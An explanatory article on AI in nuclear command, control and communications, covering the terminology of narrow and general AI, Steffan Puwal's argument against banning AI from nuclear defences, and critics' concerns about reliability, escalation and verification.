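# Narrow AI, artificial general intelligence and calls to ban AI from nuclear defences

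## AI in nuclear forces and what narrow and general AI mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear forces means using software for tasks, such as missile warning, maintenance and war planning, that would otherwise take human judgement. Legislators, diplomats and researchers have proposed banning some of these uses, especially any that would let a machine launch a nuclear weapon. The misconception argument against these proposals is that their supporters picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical or disputed system that matches people across most mental work, while armed forces actually use narrow AI, which engineers build or train for one kind of task. Some critics of this argument reply that narrow systems fail too often for nuclear work, and others that the newest systems are no longer narrow.

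The dispute concerns the nine states that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) lists as nuclear-armed: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Most of the public detail about their command systems, and most of the vocabulary, comes from the United States.

### The five functions of nuclear command

A government with nuclear weapons wants them to work whenever the lawful leader orders their use, and never without that order. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links that serve both aims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which reports on a workshop of 30 officials, academics and analysts, describes American NC3 as a "system of systems" for an arsenal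 of over 3,700 weapons.

US doctrine divides command into five functions: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), an article by a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, gives the official definitions.

Force management covers the assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and supply of nuclear forces. Software can search the service records of a missile or an aircraft for readings that came before past breakdowns, and flag a part for replacement before it fails. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, lists this predictive maintenance among the current uses of AI in nuclear command. The Federation's workshop participants agreed that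 it carried little risk and could make the weapons safer.

Planning means writing and revising plans for using nuclear weapons, so that a leader has prepared options in a crisis. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) noted that computers have long helped planners retarget missiles quickly. A more ambitious program could draft the options, taking into account both sides' forces, the geography and the likely threats. The workshop participants placed planning among the riskier functions. They said a planning program would need a great deal of data, based on observed fact rather than theory about an adversary.

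Situation monitoring means collecting, assessing and distributing information about forces, possible targets and world events. It includes early warning, which means detecting and assessing a possible missile attack. Satellites and ground radars detect a launch, software calculates the trajectory, and human operators check the result. Mishra and Reiner give Pathfinder as a recent example. This program serves NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks on North America, and combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Before Pathfinder, the data was held in separate systems, and operators took longer to assess a threat.

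In nuclear doctrine, decision-making means the assessment, review and consultation that come before an order to use nuclear weapons. Software could condense hours of sensor reports and diplomatic messages into a page for a president's advisers, or rank the prepared options. The Federation's paper describes recommendations about military action as an easily imagined future use and reports no such system in service. Some people at the workshop hoped AI would give leaders more time to decide, while others feared that rapid analysis would push leaders to decide sooner and so speed up a conflict.

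Force direction means carrying out the decision through orders to launch, to stop, or to disable or destroy weapons. Software can check that a message comes from its stated sender and has not been altered. Some command systems also contain older automation for force direction, including rockets that transmit launch codes down to missile silos.

The five functions together depend on a very large number of systems, and outsiders disagree on how many. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns over 100 separate NC3 systems. The Federation's report gives the national total as over 200 programs in one passage and over 250 in another. A still larger set of ordinary military sensors, networks and intelligence tools feeds information into the nuclear system without formally belonging to it, and Shanahan thinks these deserve as much scrutiny as the NC3 systems themselves.

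### Four kinds of software under one name

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence defined AI as the ability of a computer system to solve problems and perform tasks that have traditionally required human intelligence. This definition covers both Cold War warning programs and chatbots. Experts who agree on every fact about the machines can therefore still disagree about whether nuclear command uses AI. Distinguishing four kinds of software makes the debate easier to follow.

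The oldest kind of AI follows hand-written rules. An engineer writes instructions such as "if an infrared sensor registers heat above a set level, and the source climbs along a path typical of a missile, then sound an alert." The same input always gives the same output, and an inspector can find the rule behind it. Mishra and Reiner write that security planners have historically preferred such predictable and checkable systems for nuclear weapons. However, the program has no rules for situations the engineer did not foresee.

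Machine learning systems learn from examples instead of following written rules. To build a detector of missile launchers in satellite photographs, engineers gather many photographs, label the ones that show a launcher, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers in a mathematical model until its answers match the labels. This works for patterns too intricate to put into rules, but it fails in other ways, several of which the Federation of American Scientists describes. Changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make the model misclassify it. An adversary can plant errors in the finished system by tampering with the training examples, which is called data poisoning. Accuracy may also drop when the system is used in conditions that differ from those in the examples, and even specialists often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer.

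Mishra and Reiner use "narrow AI" for both rule-based systems and task-specific machine learning. They define narrow systems as ones that perform specific tasks within well-defined limits and cannot transfer knowledge from one field to another. For example, a system that detects launchers cannot translate Russian, so an army that wants a translator has to build or buy a separate system.

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, also come from machine learning, but they are trained on an enormous range of material. The same model can summarise a report, write computer code, translate a cable and answer a question about missile fuel without separate training for each job. Writers on nuclear policy often call these models "generative AI", meaning systems that produce text, audio or video, and contrast them with "predictive AI", which classifies or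 forecasts. These terms distinguish systems by their output, which doesn't determine their breadth, so a program that generated only artificial radar noise for training exercises would be both generative and narrow. Language is the most awkward to place, since Mishra and Reiner count natural language processing among their examples of narrow AI, but general-purpose models do it too.

An agent is a general-purpose model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Suppose an analyst wants a summary of last night's missile tests. A plain model writes one from text the analyst pastes in. An agent can search databases, run a program that compares flight paths, draft the summary and send it to a mailing list, without a person choosing each step. Shanahan regards agents as an enormous risk in nuclear operations, partly because he expects that enforcing limits on what an agent does will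 be much harder than giving it a task.

### What nuclear forces are publicly known to use

Hand-written rules are the best documented of the four. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nuclear operations had used rule-based programs for decades. In 2025 the Federation reported that the United States used this "classic AI" at several points in its nuclear forces, including to merge data from different command centres for early warning.

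There is less evidence of task-specific machine learning. The Federation thought that the United States was "likely exploring" it, while Mishra and Reiner say it already improves the data that reaches NORAD, citing Pathfinder as an example. The Federation could not tell from public reporting whether any nuclear command system contains a general-purpose model, and neither source reports an AI agent in one. Mishra and Reiner conclude that the AI now entering NC3 is narrow. They deliberately leave AGI out of their primer, though they call its potential real.

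Shanahan's account conflicts with this. He writes that nothing shows an intention by Washington or any other nuclear-armed government to build AI into NC3 itself or into the formal steps for making nuclear decisions. He may have meant only newer systems, and if "AI" excludes rule-based software, his account is closer to the Federation's. The two still differ, because US Strategic Command, which operates the country's nuclear forces, has stated such an intention. In its 2025 statement to Congress, which Mishra and Reiner quote at length, the command refers to "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning). On this point, the command's statement is better evidence than Shanahan's.

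Those words have also changed over time. In the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, its main statement of nuclear policy, the US government promised new technology for displaying information and analysing data but did not mention AI. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that the command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. In March 2026 the command told Congress that AI and machine learning were now integral to its mission.

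The Pentagon as a whole seems to give AI in nuclear operations a lower priority. In June 2026 War on the Rocks, a US defence magazine, asked Paul Scharre, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, and Michael Depp what had happened since they wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024. They answered that the integration of AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat". The department was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. Some nuclear work continued, for instance on the cybersecurity of NC3. Both accounts can be true, since a technology can matter a great deal to one command and still rank low among the department's priorities.

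Much less is public about the other eight states. The News (2026), a Pakistani newspaper, citing SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, reported that analysts believe AI in nuclear command is limited to support such as maintenance and monitoring, and that uncertainty about its role is growing. Two specialists on China spoke at the Federation's workshop, but experts had little public information to work with. Participants noted that the United States and China each assume the other is pursuing AI for nuclear purposes.

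Secrecy limits all of these statements. The Federation says nuclear operations are often highly classified, and its own workshop was unclassified. Outsiders rely on testimony, doctrine, press reports and interviews with former officers, so the lack of any report of a language model in a warning centre is weak evidence that none is there. The age of the equipment is a stronger reason to doubt that AI is deeply integrated in the United States. According to the Federation, much of the American system is not modern enough to run current AI in operations, and replacement is at an early stage. The workshop participants knew of no official US guidance or measures for judging a proposal to add AI to NC3.

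Language models could also influence nuclear decisions indirectly. US federal agencies have begun to pilot them for general work, and an analyst might use one to write an intelligence assessment that later feeds into nuclear planning with no record that AI was involved. A survey of the software inside NC3 would miss this use. Shanahan considers the risk more immediate than most people assume, and he wants leaders to require disclosure whenever anyone uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options.

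### The words "narrow AI" and "artificial general intelligence"

By 2005 Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer on the future of technology, was contrasting "narrow AI" with "strong AI". He used "narrow AI" to mean machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence at specific tasks, so "narrow" did not mean weak. He used "strong AI" to mean machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence.

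In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel explains why he wanted an alternative to "strong AI". The natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which he thought needlessly insulting to the builders of a program like the chess computer Deep Blue. "Strong AI" also already had a meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the claim that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. In about 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book, provisionally titled "Real AI", about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel asked friends for a better name, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not much love the phrase, but he used it in the book's title and went on to spread it.

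Some years later he learned that Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on the future of war. Gubrud used the phrase in the abstract of his poster for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology and defined it in the full paper. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include managing a mine, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. He added that such systems need not resemble the brain or be conscious.

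Gubrud worried about whether peace between armed states would remain stable. He argued that people limit the pace of war and weapons production because they tire, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars". Once computers could replace people in all of this work, a government could order a fully automatic war machine into action without delay or resistance. He expected that there would be less time for warning and decision, and that older weapons, including nuclear ones, would become vulnerable to new forms of attack.

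The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that Goertzel knows of is in a paper about military risk, which defines the term by whether a machine can do a person's job. This has some bearing on the misconception argument, because it shows that the term has been used in writing about war without referring to a conscious machine with plans of its own. But only the statements of current supporters of a ban can show what they have in mind.

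Neither "narrow AI" nor "AGI" fits today's general-purpose models well. They handle far more kinds of task than the systems Kurzweil called narrow, and researchers dispute the definitions that determine whether any of them is AGI. Goertzel wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, because each will be better at some problems than at others, and that generality comes in degrees.

### In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

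The debate also has common terms for the role people play. The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, reaches a result and acts on it. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person has chosen or approved the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system runs unsupervised for some time.

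A warning centre can illustrate all three. Software finds a track that looks like a missile. If the software only displays the track and the duty officer sends the alarm up the chain of command, the officer is in the loop. If the software sends the alarm after thirty seconds unless the officer presses a button to stop it, the officer is on the loop. If the alarm goes straight to the top with no one at the desk, the human is out of the loop.

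The terms apply to single actions, so one arsenal can contain all three arrangements. A program may discard sensor noise with nobody watching, while a launch still needs a head of state's order. The strength of a promise of human control therefore depends on which actions it covers. In its 2025 statement, Strategic Command promises a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. "Informing" could include the warning software, but the statement does not specify which actions are critical. SIPRI finds that states generally agree that people should keep control of nuclear decisions but have not agreed on what human control means in practice. Human approval is also only as useful as the person's ability to check the machine's output, and past false alarms have tested that ability.

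### The question between the parties

The range of tasks a system can do is separate from its freedom to act without a person. Perimeter, the partly automatic retaliation system that the Soviet Union reportedly built, relied on sensors and a sequence of checks, and needed nothing like general intelligence. A language model that drafts practice scenarios for missile crews can do a wide range of tasks but has no control over weapons.

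The Federation's participants judged the risk of each use of AI mainly by its function, the time available and whether people could check the output. The breadth of the AI system also mattered to them. The same functions seemed more dangerous when they discussed generative AI, because they feared it could produce wrong outputs and influence human judgement.

The parties disagree about whether the difference between narrow and general AI should decide what governments forbid. According to the misconception argument, a ban should not cover narrow systems if the fear behind it is about general ones. Those who want limits on grounds of reliability can accept that every system now in service is narrow and still want limits, since a narrow warning program can also report an attack that is not happening. Others agree that breadth matters but think today's AI is no longer narrow. If generality is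 a matter of degree, as Goertzel remarked, any rule based on the distinction would require somebody to decide how much generality is too much.

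## The argument that calls for a ban confuse today's AI with films

Steffan Puwal, who teaches medical physics at Oakland University in Michigan, argued that calls for a ban confuse today's AI with films in *Should artificial intelligence be banned from nuclear weapons systems?*, which NATO Review published on 12 April 2024. In 2023, members of the US Congress had introduced a bill to restrict AI in nuclear weapons, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and American and Chinese officials had discussed the subject in San Francisco. Puwal thought governments were moving towards restrictions too quickly and called banning AI from nuclear defences "a bad idea".

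NATO Review is the alliance's magazine of opinion and debate, so the article gives Puwal's view rather than NATO policy. The two are easy to confuse. The Business Standard's newspaper feature *AI and nukes*, for example, credited a very similar argument to "NATO experts". According to Oakland University's *Physics professor publishes NATO Review article on use of AI* (2024), Puwal has an avid interest in AI and nuclear defence, but his research does not focus on either. His historical and technical claims therefore need checking against other sources.

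### From the films to a policy

Puwal's argument has six steps, though he does not number them. Some are about facts, some about the motives of people who want a ban, and some about policy.

| Step | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | When people think of AI in nuclear weapons, they picture Skynet from *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), WOPR from *WarGames* (1983) or Colossus from *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). | Motive |
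| 2 | Those machines think independently, so they can have objectives and ulterior motives of their own. | Fact (about the films) |
| 3 | No existing AI thinks independently or is aware of itself. | Fact (about the technology) |
| 4 | The fear behind the proposed bans therefore does not apply to existing AI. | Motive |
| 5 | AI could strengthen deterrence without a larger arsenal, and a ban would give up this benefit. | Fact (a forecast) |
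| 6 | Legislators should therefore not ban AI from nuclear defences. | Policy |

Puwal hedges his claim about why people support a ban, writing that they "may imagine" Skynet and that the rush to a ban "seems to be rooted" in a misunderstanding. He quotes no supporter who makes this mistake, and at least one prominent supporter did not make it. Melissa Parke (2023), who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, had called for government action five months earlier. She pointed to past near-misses in which a person trusted their own judgement over a machine's report, and she feared that with AI nobody would stop the next launch. This fear does not depend on AI having goals of its own. Her article cannot show what most supporters think, but it is a counterexample to any claim that they all make the mistake.

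The factual steps are stronger, with two qualifications. *WarGames* fits the pattern poorly, because WOPR nearly starts a war by failing to tell a game from a real attack, which is closer to a malfunction than an ulterior motive. Puwal also uses "artificial general intelligence" to mean a machine capable of independent thought, whereas Gubrud and Goertzel meant breadth of ability, so showing that today's AI has no will does not prove that it is narrow.

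The argument is weakest where it moves from supporters' motives to the policy itself. People can support a sensible rule for a poor reason. A driver who wears a seat belt out of superstition is still safer in a crash. Even if every supporter of a ban were thinking of Skynet, the ban could still be justified by concerns about AI's reliability.

Puwal's argument works better as advice on drafting laws. Legislators who misunderstand a technology may well write a law that covers the wrong things, and he suspects that one bill's wording could unintentionally ban missiles with several warheads. He doesn't dismiss fiction altogether. He notes that the strategist Herman Kahn began *On Thermonuclear War* with scenarios much like those in an H. G. Wells novel, but prefers Kahn's later work because it used evidence. He ends more mildly than he began, accepting that some concerns are legitimate and asking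 legislators to proceed carefully and hear from engineers, academics, military officers and lawyers.

### Accuracy and the size of the arsenal

The case against a ban therefore depends heavily on the benefits, and the main one Puwal describes is accuracy. He assumes that AI-based targeting would make nuclear weapons more likely to hit their intended targets and nothing else, though he says much of the technology is still in development. His example is a missile that changes its plan of attack in flight. He argues that a country with more accurate weapons could achieve the same goals with fewer of them. A smaller arsenal would also be easier to guard against terrorists, and he suggests that the United States might cut its land-based intercontinental missiles.

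Better accuracy can reduce the number of warheads a country needs. Suppose a warhead has a 50% chance of destroying a missile silo, and planners want at least a 90% chance of success. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, they need four per silo, because the chance that all of them fail is about 6% with four and 12.5% with three. If better targeting raises each warhead's chance to 90%, one is enough. A country with 100 such targets could then cut its force from 400 warheads to 100.

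Puwal thinks something like this happened in the Cold War. He writes that accurate missiles such as Polaris, Titan II and Pershing let the United States deter the Soviet Union with fewer warheads, and that the savings helped pay for the stealth bomber and the cruise missile. He gives no accuracy figures for these missiles. The dates also fit his account badly, since Polaris and Titan II entered service in the early 1960s and the US stockpile kept growing until 1967.

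The stockpile did shrink after that. NNSA's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), a fact sheet from the agency that maintains American warheads, gives totals of 31,255 warheads at the 1967 peak, 22,217 in 1989, when the Berlin Wall fell, and 3,748 in September 2023. The stockpile fell by 29% over the last two decades of the Cold War, as Puwal says, but about two-thirds of the total reduction came later. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* places the vast majority of the reduction in two phases, under George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush. Short-range and other non-strategic weapons have fallen by more than 90% since 1991, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Declassified NNSA report shows a few more weapons in stockpile* (2024). The timing suggests that the end of the confrontation with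 the Soviet Union mattered more than accuracy. Accuracy may have contributed to the earlier cuts, but the totals alone cannot show that it did.

Puwal also cites Presidential Directive 59, President Jimmy Carter's secret order of July 1980 on the use of nuclear weapons. He says it requested better intelligence on targets and pushed for a "look-shoot-look" capability (finding a target, striking it and checking the damage). The State Department's *Presidential Directive/NSC–59*, the official text, confirms most of this. Carter asked for intelligence that could find fixed and mobile targets and assess damage in time for military operations. He also told planners to choose methods of attack that would limit damage to cities and their populations. The order does not contain the phrase "look-shoot-look", which the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive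 PD-59 Declassified* (2012) traces to a memorandum by Colonel William Odom, a White House aide who was central to drafting the order.

However, Carter ordered a larger reserve of weapons that could survive an attack and be used in later strikes. He did not propose fewer warheads. He put the enemy's nuclear forces first in his list of military targets. He also wanted plans that would let a president launch vulnerable missiles on warning, before enemy warheads had landed, although US policy was still not to rely on doing so. Odom and a colleague objected that this option was "operationally a very dangerous thing". The directive shows that the White House valued precise attacks, but it does not support the idea that precision made the arsenal smaller.

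### Why accurate weapons can tempt either side to strike first

Accurate weapons threaten an opponent's forces as well as its cities. Even an inaccurate missile can destroy a city, but a silo is small and protected by reinforced concrete, so only a near hit will destroy it. In the example above, a country that kept all 400 warheads after the improvement could threaten 400 silos instead of 100. Its opponent might then fear losing most of its missiles in a surprise attack and launch them early in a crisis, perhaps because of a false warning. If the first country expected this, it would have a reason to attack even sooner.

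Critics made this objection in 1980, when newspapers revealed Carter's directive. Jeremy Stone, then director of the Federation of American Scientists, warned of pressure for "firing on warning". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's chief adviser on the Soviet Union, thought the reported emphasis on leadership and command targets could only make the Soviet leaders feel more vulnerable. Puwal says more accurate weapons are meant to deter war, not encourage it, but an opponent has to plan for what the weapons can do.

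Researchers have since made the same objection to military AI. In *AI, Drone Swarming, and Escalation Risks in Future Warfare*, Johnson (2020) argues that AI-equipped drones with greater range, accuracy and speed could make nuclear powers feel they must use their weapons or lose them. In an article carried by the World Economic Forum (2018), a specialist at RAND, a US research institute, told an interviewer that new AI capabilities could give leaders "itchier trigger fingers" if they expected to lose by hesitating. Humans would still make the decision in that case, so a rule requiring human control would not remove the danger.

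The effect may not require a weapon. The *RUSI UK PONI Report 2019* (2019), a collection of papers from a British defence institute, includes a chapter about Pakistan's submarines, which may come to carry nuclear cruise missiles. The Arabian Sea is shallow and busy, and India already appears to use AI-enabled tools for coastal surveillance. The chapter warns that Pakistan might take destabilising steps to protect its submarines if it came to suspect that India could track them continuously, even if the Indian system worked less well than Pakistan feared.

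Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the US think tank New America, gives a reason to doubt both the benefit and the danger of AI targeting. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he writes that nuclear weapons are meant for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. Armed forces need AI to find "a needle in a moving haystack", he argues, but not to set fire to a haystack in a field. This is persuasive for cities, bases and silos with known positions, but less so for mobile launchers and submarines, which are hard to find and which a country counts on to survive an attack and retaliate. AI would therefore help most in targeting these weapons, which is also where it would most undermine an opponent's confidence that it could strike back.

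### Building weapons to trade them away

Puwal also argues that a country that develops AI targeting could later offer to give it up in return for cuts by Russia or China, a strategy he calls "building up to build down". He accepts that an arms race in such systems is possible, but says a country that bans them on its own has nothing to offer in negotiations. This is a fair objection to a ban that rivals do not join.

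Puwal's two Cold War examples show that a bargaining chip produces cuts only if its owner is willing to give it up. The United States deployed Pershing missiles in Europe and removed them under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. By his account, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was willing at the 1986 Reykjavik summit to give up large numbers of nuclear weapons if the United States agreed not to deploy President Ronald Reagan's missile shield, but the two leaders did not make that exchange.

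Puwal's two benefits also conflict. Suppose a country had reduced its arsenal because AI made each weapon more effective. If it then traded the AI away, it would need more warheads to threaten the same targets, so it would have a strong reason to keep the AI.

Checking such a bargain would also be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles and watch engineers destroy them, but a missile with AI targeting may look the same as one without it, and software is easy to copy. Singer argues that rivals can count each other's ships, tanks and nuclear weapons, but have little besides data centre capacity by which to judge each other's AI. He expects this uncertainty to feed exaggerated fears, as it did in the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles. If each side builds more because it overestimates the other, the buildup may never lead to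 the reductions.

### Leaders who would never hand over the decision

Although Singer agrees with Puwal that films have distorted the debate, he does not recommend AI for nuclear forces. He argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on nuclear war, so policy should deal with more realistic dangers.

Singer's main reason is political. Leaders have great confidence in their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. He writes that they would not let an AI system choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone decide on a nuclear strike. An elected leader who suggested it would face a public outcry, and he cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission,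 who also heads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, which found none about nuclear decisions.

He also gives two technical reasons. Opponents could try to manipulate an AI system by feeding it misleading data, and engineers have found it very hard to make systems that resist this. There is also no training data on how to fight a nuclear war.

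The political argument is convincing that leaders would not formally give a machine the authority to launch, although the Soviet Union's partly automatic Perimeter system is at least a partial exception. It is less convincing about the steps before a launch order. Singer says leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement, but their judgement depends on what they have been told. A president could insist on making the decision personally and still act on a software-generated warning or a summary that left out an important doubt. US Strategic Command has said it is adopting AI for this kind of support.

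Singer calls measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons "purely symbolic". This is hard to reconcile with Puwal's claim that a ban would have serious drawbacks, unless they mean different bans. A ban on letting a machine order a launch would sacrifice little if no leader wanted to allow that, but a ban on AI in targeting could forfeit the benefits Puwal hopes for. Even a rule against something nobody now plans to do might be worth having in case a future leader thinks differently. Singer would rather governments regulated hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre around sensors and, he estimates, cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

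### Johnson's warning about nearer problems

James Johnson, a researcher on AI and nuclear strategy, made a similar complaint about films five years before Puwal. His chapter in the *RUSI UK PONI Report 2019* begins by arguing that "Terminator-like dystopian scenarios" should not be the main concern of policymakers and the public. He expected military AI in the foreseeable future to be far more mundane than popular culture suggests. He also thought that speculation about machines resisting human control distracted people from more urgent problems.

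Puwal argues that a ban is a mistake because today's AI is not Skynet. Johnson had earlier accepted the same premise but concluded that people should worry about the AI that exists. He saw the weaknesses of current machine learning, such as its unreliability in unfamiliar conditions, as urgent problems. He feared that competition would lead armed forces to overlook these weaknesses, and he named the early adoption of unsafe, unverified and unreliable AI as the most pressing risk to nuclear security.

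Johnson's clearest example is speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 lasted 13 days. Three days into it, General Curtis LeMay was advising President John F. Kennedy to take direct military action, and the diplomatic settlement came ten days later. Johnson asks what would have happened if the crisis had lasted only hours. If AI speeds up the collection of intelligence and the pace of fighting, leaders may have to act on the first advice they receive. He thinks weapons and communications would become faster even without AI, so AI intensifies an existing trend rather than creating the danger by itself. He also thinks that what rivals believe about each other's AI may matter as much as what it can do.

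### The case for limited AI in the 2025 debate

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) credits AI in nuclear command with making maintenance and operational planning more efficient, benefits that do not depend on targeting or on whether calls for a ban confuse AI with films. It also finds significant risks, some of them inherent in machine learning. In January 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, held a public debate on whether the United States should rely more on AI to improve decision-making in its NC3 systems (*PONI Live Debate*, CSIS, 2025). Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staff member, argued for using AI across almost the whole system, but not in any way that would let a machine release nuclear weapons automatically.

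Mineiro began by saying that AI already had a role in nuclear defences. It helps to design computer chips, for instance, and to process the images and signals from missile-warning sensors. Whether this counts as AI depends partly on the definition, and she noted that people define the term in many ways. She used the broad definition in US law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. She mainly meant software that sorts large amounts of data and recognises patterns, and she was much less keen on having generative AI help to write the response to an attack. Past use of pattern-recognition software is therefore little help in judging generative AI.

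Mineiro's strongest argument was that AI could give a president more time to think. An intercontinental missile leaves perhaps 25 to 30 minutes to respond. If software cut the time needed to identify the missile and calculate its path from five minutes to two, for example, the president would gain three minutes. She also wanted to use AI for war games, exercises and planning, where mistakes do not have immediate consequences.

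Her opponent was Paul Scharre, co-author of *A Stable Nuclear Future?*. He agreed that buying time was an admirable goal, but doubted AI would achieve it. He said an algorithm's prediction might only add confusion to a chaotic situation if leaders could not tell whether to trust it. In the example, the extra three minutes would help little if officials spent them arguing about whether the software was right.

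Both speakers made concessions. Scharre supported using AI to design chips, and simple automated checks that could prevent accidents with nuclear weapons. Mineiro accepted that biased training data was a danger. When the moderator asked whether investigators could always trace who was responsible if AI had supplied some of the information behind a bad decision, she said no. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reported that neither speaker wanted AI to decide whether to launch. They disagreed about AI's role in the information and advice given to the person who decides.

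Scharre's argument did not depend on a machine with plans of its own, although he opened with what sounds like the confusion Puwal describes, calling Skynet "a cultural shorthand" for how crazy it would be to put AI into nuclear command. Like Singer, he pointed out that nobody has data from a nuclear war to train an AI system on. Singer treats this as a reason governments will not hand over the decision, while Scharre worried that a system might work well in peacetime, earn its operators' trust and then fail in its first real crisis.

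## The argument for limits because today's AI is unreliable

Scharre's fear of a system that works in peacetime and fails in its first crisis applies to any program trained on examples, however narrow it is. Other critics argue more broadly that because current AI has known faults, governments should restrict it in, or keep it out of, nuclear tasks where people have little time to catch a mistake that could start a war. This argument does not depend on AGI. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, write that avoiding a "Skynet" scenario does little to reduce the real risk of an unintended launch.

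### Unfamiliar inputs and missing examples

A trained model applies the same internal numbers to every new input, whether or not the input resembles the training examples. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin of Stanford University describes machine learning as fundamentally statistical, which means it finds correlations, not causes. Suppose every training image of a missile launch showed a bright plume against dark ocean or desert. The model's ability to detect a launch might then depend partly on the dark background. It could miss a launch over snow, even after scoring almost perfectly on test images that resembled the training set.

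*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) calls such systems highly brittle and says that traditional measures of military readiness do not cover whether the training data is suitable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) claims that deep neural networks cannot solve tasks outside the range of their training data. That claim is too strong, because models often handle new cases correctly. But nobody knows beforehand which new cases they will get wrong, which is a problem for a warning centre.

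The shortage of data is much more serious for judging whether an attack is under way than for detecting a missile launch. Engineers usually respond to such a shortage by collecting more examples. They can do this for missile launches, because the United States has recorded many of them, but they have to simulate a nuclear attack, and a simulation contains its designers' assumptions. If the designers assume that an attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, a model trained on their simulations may misjudge one that begins with the loss of several satellites. Simulated tests would not reveal the error if they rested on the same assumption. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and he considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient.

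Even perfect detection would not show what a launch means. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) argues that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context that separates a threat from a test. Lin gives the example of a false alarm in November 1979, when a training tape somehow ended up in an operational US warning computer. He thinks an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies the same signals as an attack. Better training data would not have helped, since recognising the false alarm required someone to look at evidence from outside the sensors.

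### Reasoning that operators cannot inspect

A trained model's knowledge is stored as a vast set of numbers, and Lin writes that people generally cannot translate these into rules they can understand. A duty officer who sees "missile, 97%" on a screen cannot tell whether the figure is based on the shape of an exhaust plume or on sunlight reflected from a cloud. Engineers who investigate a failure afterwards have the same difficulty.

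Opacity also makes testing less informative. According to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), small changes in a model's input may produce chaotic changes in its output, and typically no formal theory guarantees its behaviour. A good result on one input is therefore weak evidence about a slightly different one. The paper overstates the contrast with deterministic software by implying that testers can check such software exhaustively. Nobody can try every input to a large conventional program either, but reviewers can at least read its rules.

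Some researchers hope that "explainable AI", systems designed to give reasons for their outputs, will solve the problem. But *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that many existing systems may never become transparent and that military pressure for more advanced ones will probably make the problem worse. Lin adds that a statistical explanation can show which features were associated with a conclusion, but not what caused the events that the sensors recorded.

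Language models also hallucinate, meaning they confidently produce false information. Shanahan judged in September 2025 that they were "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, quoted this judgment ten months later. Companies had released newer models by then, so the quotation shows that critics still held the view but adds no evidence about those models.

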